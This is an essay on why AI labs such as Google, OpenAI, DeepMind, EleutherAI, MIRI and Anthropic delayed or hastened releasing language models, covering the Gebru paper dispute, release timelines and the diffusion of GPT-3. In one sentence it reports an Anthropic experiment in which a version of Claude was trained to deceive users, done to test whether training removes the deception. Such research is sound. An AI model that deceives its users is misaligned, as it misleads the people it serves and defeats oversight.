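In late 2020 Google's managers also tried to stop a research paper. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with several colleagues and outside academics. In the title, they called large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. The paper reviewed the energy the models consumed and the difficulty of finding bias in huge collections of text. In a draft that VentureBeat obtained, Gebru and her coauthors also asked whether a language model could be too big.

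The paper mentioned BERT, which Google used in its search engine, more than a dozen times, but it also discussed GPT-3. An academic who read it found it "middle of the road", according to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had learned of the paper early. That October, he had praised Gebru in her annual review and encouraged her to help make language software consistent with the AI Principles.

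Google then asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. Fortune (2020) reported that Dean told staff it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. More than 1,400 Google employees joined the protest that followed, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The paper came out in March 2021 and drew many more readers than a survey of known problems normally would.

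The conference had its own reviewers to judge whether the paper was complete, though Dean may have sincerely thought it wasn't. Three weeks later, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) disclosed that Google had other reasons for reviewing papers. That year it had added a review of "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis, race or political affiliation. The list also included China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

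In at least three cases Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues, according to Dave and Dastin's Reuters report. Google declined to comment.

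Google's review of research papers suggests that it withheld chatbots at least partly to protect its reputation. Managers who worried only about harm to the public would have kept an unsafe chatbot private but let researchers publish criticism of it, whereas Google restricted both the chatbots and the criticism. However, different people may have made the two kinds of decision, and three papers are a tiny share of what Google published. Google also let Thoppilan and colleagues report LaMDA's failings in detail, although they were describing faults they had made progress in fixing.

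### Five explanations and what each predicts

Former employees, executives, rivals and government lawyers have given at least five reasons why Google kept its chatbots from the public. Several could be true together, but Google would behave differently depending on which was the main one.

| Main reason | What Google would then have done |
|---|---|
| Safety | Let outsiders test a restricted version, and kept waiting even after a rival launched |
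| Reputation | Restrained whatever could embarrass it, including criticism by its own staff |
| Search revenue | Kept chatbots out of search but allowed them elsewhere |
| Cost | Run small demonstrations, and launched widely once it had a cheaper version |
| Quality | Launched when its own tests were good enough, whatever rivals did |

Cost explains Google's decision less than the other reasons do. At two bytes per weight, LaMDA's largest version needs about 274 gigabytes of memory, not far below GPT-3, and giving it to half a billion Assistant users would have been very expensive. An engineer at the chatbot company Rasa told VentureBeat in 2020 that he would be surprised if even the much smaller Meena could reply within five seconds on ordinary hardware. But Google also refused to let a few hundred researchers use either chatbot, which it could easily have afforded.

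There is better evidence that the product was not good enough. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no support, a serious fault in a product from a company that people trust to find correct answers. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tried an experimental writing tool from Google, told Fortune (2023) that such systems raised his expectations and then disappointed him in "a million little ways". In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Google opened restricted demonstrations of LaMDA to the public. In one, LaMDA would talk only about dogs, according to ZDNET's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. Google was therefore already slowly widening public access as the model improved.

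Pichai said on a podcast in April 2026 that Google had held back its chatbot because of concerns about quality and safety. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports his claim that LaMDA had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI had used to improve GPT-3, and could still give dangerous or inconsistent answers. He was responding to the charge that he had missed the most important product of the decade, so he had a strong incentive to describe the delay as a choice. His technical explanation is plausible, but Google knew how to train a model on people's judgements and could have done more of that training.

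Google also made LaMDA harder to improve by keeping it private. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the *Washington Post* that two years of user feedback had given OpenAI a real advantage. At Character, Shazeer found that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback. Without such feedback, a company could take a very long time to make a chatbot good enough to release.

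### Search revenue

A chatbot could have hurt Google's main business, search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and a single conversational answer leaves less room for advertisements. It also gives readers less reason to visit other websites, which would anger the publishers whose pages Google depends on.

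Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who later worked at Google, said in 2023 that "it's not that they were cautious", and that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue. He was running a rival chatbot company at the time. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, which reproduces *Washington Post* reporting, quotes him.

By the time of the podcast covered in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, Suleyman was head of AI at Microsoft. He recalled that about half the people at Google had been "brutal skeptics", who thought that LaMDA would always invent things, would never be safe and would undermine search. The other half saw it as the future of search. Suleyman was in the second group and "desperate" to launch it. Both remarks flatter him and disparage a competitor, but the later one is more believable because he admits in it that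 some of his opponents had reasons other than money.

The Justice Department made the revenue argument in its case against Google's search monopoly. It needed to show that the monopoly had harmed consumers, and deliberately delaying a better product would be a harm. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, replied in testimony that it had not been responsible to give users the technology "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Each side gave the explanation its case required, though Raghavan gave his under oath.

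No public document shows an executive rejecting Meena or LaMDA to protect advertising. The fear of losing revenue also explains some of the refusals poorly. Neither a demonstration of Meena joking about horses nor access for a few academics would have taken clicks from the search engine. Revenue is a good explanation for keeping a chatbot out of search, where Google was already using language models that left the page of links and advertisements intact. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified that Google did not hand over the whole ranking of results to such models because that would be risky.

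### Safety or reputation?

Safety and reputation are hard to separate as motives because a chatbot that abuses its users both harms them and embarrasses its maker. In January 2020, Google cited safety and bias as its reasons for withholding its chatbot. This is the best evidence for the safety explanation, since nobody at Google then had to excuse being late to release a chatbot. Google's refusal to give outside researchers access is evidence against that explanation, because they could have found faults that its own testers missed, and a small supervised trial would have endangered few people.

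Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google for a decade, largely defended the company. After resigning in spring 2023, he told the *New York Times* that Google had been careful not to release anything that might cause harm until Microsoft's new version of Bing threatened its core business. Because he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he had less reason than a serving executive to defend Google. But he had been a researcher there, so his praise is not evidence of what the people who refused the requests were thinking.

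Google's leaders described their worry differently to their own staff. At a meeting in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious start-ups. Pichai and Dean replied that Google had more to lose, because a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust its other products less. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* relays this account from CNBC. Pichai and Dean's emphasis on the company's reputation is fairly convincing, because they needed to reassure worried employees and might have preferred to sound principled.

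Nemade, who had left by then, agreed. He told TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation". Gebru argued that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She had a grievance against the company, but her explanation accounts for more of the record than the others do, including the refused demonstrations, the pressure on critical papers and Google's willingness to publish scientific papers about chatbots that nobody outside the company could use.

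Meta, formerly Facebook, also had a reputation to protect, but it released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022 and left it running after it made racist remarks. Meta argued that researchers could not simulate every conversation in a laboratory and needed to learn from the public. Google had a similar need to learn from the public, but many more people relied on it for facts than on Meta.

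### What ChatGPT changed

Google's behaviour after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 is the best test of these explanations. It declared a "code red", moved staff onto AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, and its preview contained factual errors. LaMDA's faults could not have disappeared in ten weeks, so quality and safety alone cannot explain the change. ChatGPT had given Google more to lose by waiting and had made a chatbot's mistakes less shocking. Google remained somewhat cautious, and in October 2023 its AI search answers were still optional and available in only three countries.

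Google's restraint before 2022 was sincere, but it required little sacrifice. The pressure to release came mostly from its own researchers, and by refusing them Google lost De Freitas and Shazeer but no noticeable number of users. OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 since 2020, but this did not change Google's decision, probably because the customers were software developers whose purchases did not reduce Google's search business. Google could therefore treat safety, reputation and revenue as reasons for keeping its chatbot private. It had to choose between them only when ChatGPT began answering the questions that people used to type into Google.

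## Were small groups freer to wait?

Google's search business paid for its AI research and gave it a reputation to protect. Small groups had no such income or reputation, so they risked less by releasing early. Offensive output from a volunteer's chatbot would not have led investors to sell shares. But small groups also had less money to live on while they waited.

| Group | Who paid | What counted as success | What it released, up to the end of 2021 |
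|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (EleutherAI) | Members gave their time and companies gave compute | A free equivalent of GPT-3 | Data, code and weights |
| Research institute (MIRI) | Donors | A theory of how to make very capable AI safe | Few results after 2018 |
| Start-ups selling models (AI21, Cohere) | Venture capital and customers | Paid use | Access, but not the weights |
| Start-up sharing tools (Hugging Face) | Venture capital | Developers using its software | Free software and other groups' models |
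| Safety start-up (Anthropic) | Wealthy investors | Safety research on large models | Papers |

### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI announced paid access to GPT-3. It was a Discord chat server for people who wanted to build a copy of GPT-3 and give it away. Leahy, the student who had trained a copy of GPT-2 and then withheld it, could still use the chips Google had lent him. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to the paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). They worked unpaid, and anyone could join or read along.

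| Date | Release | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The Pile, a collection of training text | 800 gigabytes |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo, two models | 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion weights |
| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion weights |

Google's chips were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. On 2 January 2021 the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing. Under the terms published in EleutherAI (2021), CoreWeave would supply the processors for free, and the volunteers would thank it "very loudly", try to make the model cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told members that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly. The company also stood to gain business, since people who download a large model need to rent computers to run it.

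The volunteers often delayed releases, but rarely out of caution. They left the two finished GPT-Neo models on their hard drives for several months because they were busy with bugs in the code and did not expect anyone to care about such small models. People later downloaded them more than 100,000 times. A worldwide chip shortage then held up the larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B. The group had planned to release it at the end of 2021, but it was still improving, so they kept training it until late January. No customer was expecting it, and nobody outside the group could insist on the original date.

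EleutherAI lost some of this freedom when it announced the model. On 2 February 2022 it promised to publish the weights a week later, and EleutherAI (2022) described the delay as a thank-you to the donors of its computing power. During that week people could try the model through GooseAI, a service run by CoreWeave and a partner. CoreWeave (2022) was already advertising the model to businesses. The delay therefore benefited a supplier and had nothing to do with safety.

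The volunteers had also promised the date partly to motivate themselves. Although they had nothing to sell, EleutherAI's history of its second year describes the week that followed as a "mad dash" of writing and testing. They met the deadline, but a bug in their code had already led them to announce, wrongly, that the model did worse than a smaller one from Facebook on some standard tests.

EleutherAI's members also wanted recognition. Because they worked in public, a company with more computing power could take an idea and publish it first. Phang and colleagues called this a significant concern, and said that members had sometimes cited their own tweets to show they had an idea first. The group accepted this risk. Biderman later told the US Senate that three of the group's models had each been the world's largest open-source language model when they were released. Holding that position would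 have required releasing models quickly, but the group did not compete to keep it. By the end of 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth place, and EleutherAI turned to studying how models work, since other groups were now providing large ones.

### The argument over EleutherAI's releases

InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy defended the project on EleutherAI's blog after people raised concerns about misuse. EleutherAI's first argument was that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. A researcher who uses GPT-3 through an API can read its output but cannot inspect how the model produced it. GPT-3 had existed for a year without causing a catastrophe, so models of its size seemed safe enough to study before anyone built a dangerous one.

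The second argument was that OpenAI's paper had caused more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by showing that a simple method worked if a lab spent enough on it, and that rich companies and governments, which were the most able to do harm, could now build their own models. Leahy had made a similar point to VentureBeat, saying that convincing machine-written text would become cheap "whether we release a model or not".

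EleutherAI also denied that delaying a release would protect against propaganda, which already came from troll farms and social media recommendation algorithms. It thought selling access to a model required little sacrifice from a large company and let the company claim credit for safety.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, also accused companies of inconsistency for using large language models that they thought too dangerous to publish. In their view, these companies' real position was that other people should not use the models. Black and colleagues conceded that a release might speed up work on more capable AI, but they expected the effect to be small because theirs was only the thirteenth-largest model of its type and the labs working hardest to advance AI already had better ones. They expected most of the benefit to go to people without money, and listed seven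 pieces of research on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible.

The argument about research has the best evidence, because those studies exist. The argument that secrecy was futile is only partly right. EleutherAI wrote that if a group of volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". But after nineteen months the volunteers had built a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Companies copied GPT-3 much sooner, while people without money had no free model as large until 2022. By refusing to publish the weights, OpenAI therefore kept such a model from ordinary people, including petty fraudsters, for far longer than it had with GPT-2. EleutherAI gave no calculation for its figure of 99%.

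It did accept that some models should stay private. For example, it would not release one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the example gave no guidance on any model that a lab was likely to build soon.

Working in public also made it hard to keep dangerous ideas secret. The group could think carefully before releasing a model, but Phang and colleagues acknowledged that it could not examine every conversation on the server as carefully. In March 2022 Leahy launched a company, Conjecture, partly because he could not get volunteers to do dull work. A joke in EleutherAI's history is that he also wanted employees he could legally stop from sharing dangerous information.

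### An institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI. It sold nothing and trained no large models. In November 2018, it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

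Nate Soares, its director, called the research "deconfusion", meaning finding precise ways to think about questions that people could so far discuss only vaguely. One earlier result, logical induction, was a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Soares feared that some of these ideas would help people build powerful AI as well as control it, and thought it very hard to tell in advance which ones would.

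He used two examples to explain the difficulty. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This makes the answer more trustworthy but no quicker to reach, so publishing the method could not speed up anything dangerous. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning that can. MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm many years later if they were more like probability theory.

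This reasoning matters less if powerful AI is close, because there would not be time for a new theory to change how labs build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was close.

He was nevertheless in a hurry, and expected secrecy to speed up the research. Staff at closed retreats had reported thinking more freely there than in ordinary work, where they avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that they got much from it. Urgency therefore led MIRI to publish less, whereas a lab competing for credit would have published sooner.

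Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get criticism from other scientists and persuade donors that its work deserved support, and others might waste effort rediscovering its results. MIRI (2018) reported that the fundraiser that began that month raised $946,981 from 345 donors. That passed the first target of $500,000 but not the second of $1.2 million. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to secrecy. MIRI also wanted to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, and had so far added two.

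In December 2020 MIRI announced that the line of research behind the policy had largely failed, meaning that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Most of the work is still private, so outsiders cannot check whether secrecy prevented any harm or whether criticism would have exposed the problems sooner. Soares had written in 2018 that influencing other people was not the best use of MIRI's time, but in 2024 MIRI made persuading governments and the public its main work.

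### AI21, Cohere and Hugging Face

Venture capital investors typically give a start-up enough money for a year or two. Before it runs out, the founders have to show new investors progress, such as paying customers or rapid growth in users. AI21, Cohere and Hugging Face all depended on this cycle of funding rounds. Their internal messages are not public, so the main evidence of what hurried them is the order of events.

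AI21 launched Jurassic-1 in August 2021, less than fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper. The largest version had 178 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. AI21 let anyone sign up immediately while OpenAI still had a waiting list, which was an obvious way for a less famous company to win customers. In 2019, before it had such a service, AI21 had released only a small version of its text generator. It still took some care in 2021, keeping the weights private and limiting how much text free users could produce, but keeping the weights private also protected the product it was selling. It raised another $64 million in July 2022.

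Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, co-founded Cohere in 2019 to sell language models to businesses. Cohere had to pay for training before it could earn much from customers, so its progress depended on investors and suppliers. It raised $40 million in September 2021, announced in November that it would use Google's chips, and raised $125 million in February 2022.

Companies competing for customers could still cooperate. In June 2022 Cohere, AI21 and OpenAI published joint advice on selling access to language models, which included forbidding harmful uses and documenting known weaknesses. This was a small example of the cooperation Askell and colleagues had hoped for in 2019. The companies could agree on precautions that burdened each of them about equally, but they did not recommend postponing launches.

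Hugging Face started in 2016 with a chatbot app for teenagers. In November 2018, soon after Google released BERT, its engineers published a version that worked with PyTorch, Facebook's free software, and researchers quickly adopted it. The company gave up the app and built a library of models and a website where anyone could share them. It had to move quickly because developers tend to stay with the first tool they learn. Investors put $15 million into the company in December 2019 and $40 million in March 2021, long before it had much revenue.

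Hugging Face grew when other people released their model weights, so it had a commercial reason to make releasing easy. In 2019 it decided against publishing a large GPT-2 model. Two years later, its website was the main place to download GPT-Neo. Cohere and AI21 also raised venture capital but kept their weights private. Venture capital pushed all three to move quickly, but whether each company gave its models away or charged for them depended on what it planned to sell.

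### Anthropic's first two years

Anthropic had far more money than EleutherAI or MIRI, and at first it had no product. In May 2021 it raised $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about the dangers of AI, led the round. Sacra lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the other investors. Dario Amodei told Fortune that when he and his colleagues started, they had no idea how or when they would make money.

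Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, led the round. Much of this early money came from people who cared about AI safety and did not need quick sales, which gave Anthropic more time than most start-ups get.

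Anthropic's founders thought that safety researchers needed large models of their own. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a later project in which Anthropic's staff trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, to deceive users so that they could find out whether the usual training methods would remove the deception. Researchers can run such an experiment only if they can retrain the model. EleutherAI gave the same reason for publishing weights, but Anthropic kept its own models private.

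Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it. Amodei gave the best-known explanation on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said the company had worried about starting "an arms race" and not having enough time to build such systems safely. He said that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he considered the race begun and thought Anthropic could release its own model. He estimated that the delay had probably gained the world a few months.

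Anthropic had given a slightly different account in March 2023, when it put Claude on sale. It said it had chosen to use the model for safety research, and was releasing it because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. The two explanations are compatible, and the earlier one is better evidence because it is closer to the decision. Under either explanation, a rival's actions determined when Anthropic stopped waiting. A lab that waits to avoid starting a race has no reason to keep waiting once someone else has started one, even if its own model is no safer than before.

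Amodei also said that the delay was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. This may be true, but he said it four months before the company confidentially filed to sell shares, and a story of sacrifice helps a company that presents itself as the careful one. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, and a chatbot from an unknown company of a few dozen people might have attracted much less attention. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in 2022 what they were giving up, which made the decision easier than it looks now.

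### Did Anthropic's founding speed up the race?

Some critics who share Anthropic's worries about AI think that founding the company made the danger worse. Its founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published research showing how reliably language models improve with size. They then started another company that needed the same scarce chips and researchers. These critics think they repeated the mistake of OpenAI's founders, who had also started a lab because they distrusted the leading one. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance.

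The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the critics some support, because adding a team usually raises the risk in that model. But if the founders had not started Anthropic, they would probably have stayed at OpenAI, where they had already lost arguments about releases, or joined another lab. Anthropic had published only papers by the end of 2021, so any pressure it had put on rivals until then came from what they expected it to do.

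That pressure seems to have become real in autumn 2022. Hao has reported that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic reached OpenAI and helped persuade its managers to launch ChatGPT when they did. If so, withholding Claude did not prevent the race that Anthropic feared, because OpenAI was reacting to a release it thought was coming. Anthropic apparently did not say publicly that it was holding a chatbot back, whereas OpenAI had announced its decision on GPT-2, and several other groups followed its example. A similar announcement about Claude might have reassured OpenAI, but every lab would also have learned that such a chatbot worked.

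Anthropic was less secretive about its methods. In April 2022 it published a long paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant from people's judgements, along with much of the data. This helped other safety researchers and anyone who wanted to build a chatbot.

### What decided how long a small group waited

Size explains little. MIRI, EleutherAI and Anthropic were all tiny beside Google, and they made three different decisions about what to publish.

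MIRI and EleutherAI are the most useful pair to compare because both relied on donations, had no customers, and had prominent members who thought AI might end in catastrophe. Yet MIRI withheld theories that few machine-learning researchers would have used, while EleutherAI released models that thousands of people wanted. They disagreed about where the danger came from. Soares feared that a new insight might lead to dangerous AI. Leahy and his colleagues thought OpenAI had already published the dangerous insight, so keeping the weights private would mainly keep out people who wanted to study them. Beliefs like these can determine whether a group releases its work when money does not force the decision.

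The wish for recognition was a weaker pressure. It gave EleutherAI's volunteers a reason to be first, but they still forgot about finished models for months. MIRI deliberately gave up most public recognition, and its staff found they thought better without an audience.

Having customers affected a group's freedom to wait more than its size did. AI21 became much more willing to let the public use its best model once it had a service to sell. Anthropic kept Claude private when it had no revenue. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Financial Express, and was preparing to sell shares. TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The change is not purely commercial. In 2022 Anthropic believed it was ahead of what the public could use, but by 2026 several rivals had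 comparable models, so it would have gained less time if it alone had waited.

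## How long did labs wait before releasing what they had built?

Anthropic kept the first Claude private for most of a year. Other labs kept models private for as long or longer, and some never let outsiders use them. The table below covers thirteen systems, with estimated dates marked "est." The last column gives the time from when the lab finished the model to when outsiders could use it. Where the completion date is unknown, the column counts from the announcement, so the figure is a minimum.

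| System | Finished inside the lab | Announced | First used by outsiders | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Unknown | 14 February 2019 | 14 February 2019 (smallest version); 5 November 2019 (full version) | At least 8.7 months for the full version |
| Meena (Google) | Unknown | January 2020 | Never | No end |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | October 2019 (est.) | 28 May 2020 | June 2020 | About 8 months (est.) |
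| DALL-E (OpenAI) | Unknown | 5 January 2021 | Never | No end |
| LaMDA (Google) | Unknown | 18 May 2021 | August 2022 | At least 15 months |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Unknown | 29 June 2021 | 29 June 2021, in Copilot | Unknown |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21) | Unknown | 11 August 2021 | 11 August 2021 | Unknown |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2020 | 8 December 2021 | Never | No end |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 10–12 months (est.) |
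| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 3.8 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Unknown | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Unknown | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Unknown |

The length of a delay depends on which dates are used. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* puts the GPT-2 delay at nine months, counting from the announcement rather than the end of training. Some models were also in use before the launch dates given here. Microsoft's Bing was running on GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, and an OpenAI research tool began using a version of o3 in February 2025.

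DALL-E is the only system covered here that OpenAI announced after it started selling GPT-3 but never let anyone use. It draws pictures from written descriptions, and visitors to OpenAI's website could browse pictures it had already drawn but not request their own. OpenAI gave a small group access to the successor, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. It removed the waiting list that September, five weeks after a competitor, Stability AI, published the weights of a similar model. The timing suggests that the competitor hurried OpenAI, though no public document confirms it.

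### Gopher, worked through

Gopher is a language model with 280 billion weights, 60% more than GPT-3. Its long wait is the best documented of the period, because *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports when it was trained and for how long.

DeepMind trained its language model Gopher for 920 hours, or just over 38 days, in November and December 2020, so the training ended between 9 and 31 December. DeepMind announced the model 342 to 364 days later, on 8 December 2021, in Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), *Language modelling at scale*. The wait was probably nearer 342 days, because the team was still collecting web pages for the training data in November 2020.

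This calculation assumes that the 920 hours are elapsed time, not a total across chips. The paper's estimate of carbon emissions confirms this. The team used 4,096 chips and assumed that each drew 283 watts. Over 920 hours, with 8% added for running the data centre, that is about 1,150 megawatt-hours. At 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that gives 380 tonnes, the figure in the paper.

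DeepMind never let outsiders use its language model Gopher. Rae and colleagues named DeepMind researchers as the intended users in the model card, a standard summary of a model's details, and ruled out a public release.

During the year, DeepMind tested Gopher and smaller versions of it on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best existing language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Running the tests took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so the team spent its time designing tests and studying the model's biases, not waiting for machines. On the day it announced Gopher, DeepMind also published a study of 21 risks from language models and a paper on a more efficient design. The main paper mentions a model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, so DeepMind was still revising it that autumn.

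How much of the year was avoidable depends on how long testing and writing should take. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of these models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, allowed about three months for this work and estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. If the risk study and the other tests needed six months, DeepMind could have published only six months sooner.

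### Why a long wait does not prove caution

Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had withheld the code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further alignment, or work to make them behave as people intend. Cottier guessed that DeepMind had delayed the paper for the same reason. The risk study is consistent with his guess, since a lab that cared only about credit would not have held back a record-breaking model while its staff classified dangers. But Irving was explaining why DeepMind withheld the materials, not when it published the paper.

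The twelve-month wait has other possible explanations. Secrecy gave DeepMind's researchers a year to build on the best language model known to exist while competitors were still trying to match GPT-3. DeepMind also had no product of its own that needed a language model, so it had no sales staff pressing for a release date.

Low priority may also have contributed to the delay. UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), an extract from Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, describes Demis Hassabis as slow to see the significance of language models. He was also occupied with AlphaFold 2 for much of the year in question. A finished model can wait a long time because nobody in charge is eager to show it, as happened with EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models.

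Peer review explains some waits, such as the two months between the AlphaFold 2 paper's submission to *Nature* and its publication. It does not explain the wait for Gopher, because DeepMind put that paper online itself.

A senior member of OpenAI's staff told Toby Shevlane, for his doctoral thesis, that GPT-3 had existed for a long time before the paper and that "we delayed the paper". The staff member described the delay as one of the things OpenAI could do about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, but added that a few months hardly counted. Cottier estimated that four months of the delay were avoidable. OpenAI also wrote the paper to avoid hype and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its big results.

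The same person described the wait as nerve-racking, because "it's really costly if someone releases their paper" first. OpenAI was therefore both careful and under pressure from rivals during those seven months, even though it had no customers for the model. The dates alone don't show that pressure.

A lab can hold a model for months and still rush its release. OpenAI had finished the model underlying ChatGPT in early 2022, but a rumour about Anthropic reportedly hurried the launch months later. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong article on Mallaby's book, the rumour was false. The length of the wait does not show how carefully OpenAI made the final decision.

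The table also leaves out every system that a lab finished but never mentioned. A version compiled in November 2021 would have omitted Gopher, which was then eleven months old and better than GPT-3. The longest waits are the most likely to be missing, so the table probably makes labs look quicker than they were. It also contains only well-known systems, so an average of its waits would be meaningless.

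### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, is the fullest attempt to measure how quickly other groups caught up with GPT-3. Cottier compared GPT-3 with eight other models, using public documents and conversations or emails with about 30 experts. Six of the eight were at least roughly as good as GPT-3, and two were clearly worse.

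| Time since the GPT-3 paper | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 months | DeepMind finishes a better model, Gopher |
| 12 months | Naver, a South Korean company, announces the first comparable model |
| 18 months | DeepMind announces Gopher |
| 23 months | Meta shares the weights of an equally good model, OPT-175B, with approved researchers |

A rival surpassed GPT-3 within seven months, but the public did not find out for another eleven months. Outsiders waited almost two years for the weights of an equivalent model, much longer than the 27 weeks two students had taken to match GPT-2.

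The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by finding people who knew how to train models the size of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million, with a plausible range of $5–33 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. Two years later, Meta's total was about $6 million, largely because of better chips and free software from other companies. Meta's core team had 11 people and OpenAI's had 25.

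Google and DeepMind already had the machines and the engineers. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the knowledge that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, which the GPT-3 paper gave them. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, anybody else would have taken another six months to make the discovery, though it could have been anywhere from one to eighteen months. Irving's recollection supports the view that the paper's effect was modest. He said DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

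Cottier thought it plausible that OpenAI's staff had published sooner than they had to, but he did not have enough evidence to be confident. If he is right, they worried more than they needed to about losing the race to publish. They could not have known this in early 2020 because, as the Gopher case shows, a lab cannot see what its rivals have finished but not announced.

Cottier judged that publicity sped up the imitation more than anything else, and most of that publicity came from the paid API rather than the paper, which OpenAI had deliberately kept dull. Shevlane found that Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for six weeks after the paper, then jumped in mid-July 2020, when early API users posted examples of what the model could do, especially writing code.

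Cottier acknowledged that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, that he studied only a few models, all of one kind, and that some of his conclusions rest on intuition. He also thought that labs should publish less, which gave him a reason to find that publication mattered. These problems affect the six-month estimate but not the order of events.

### Before and after the selling began

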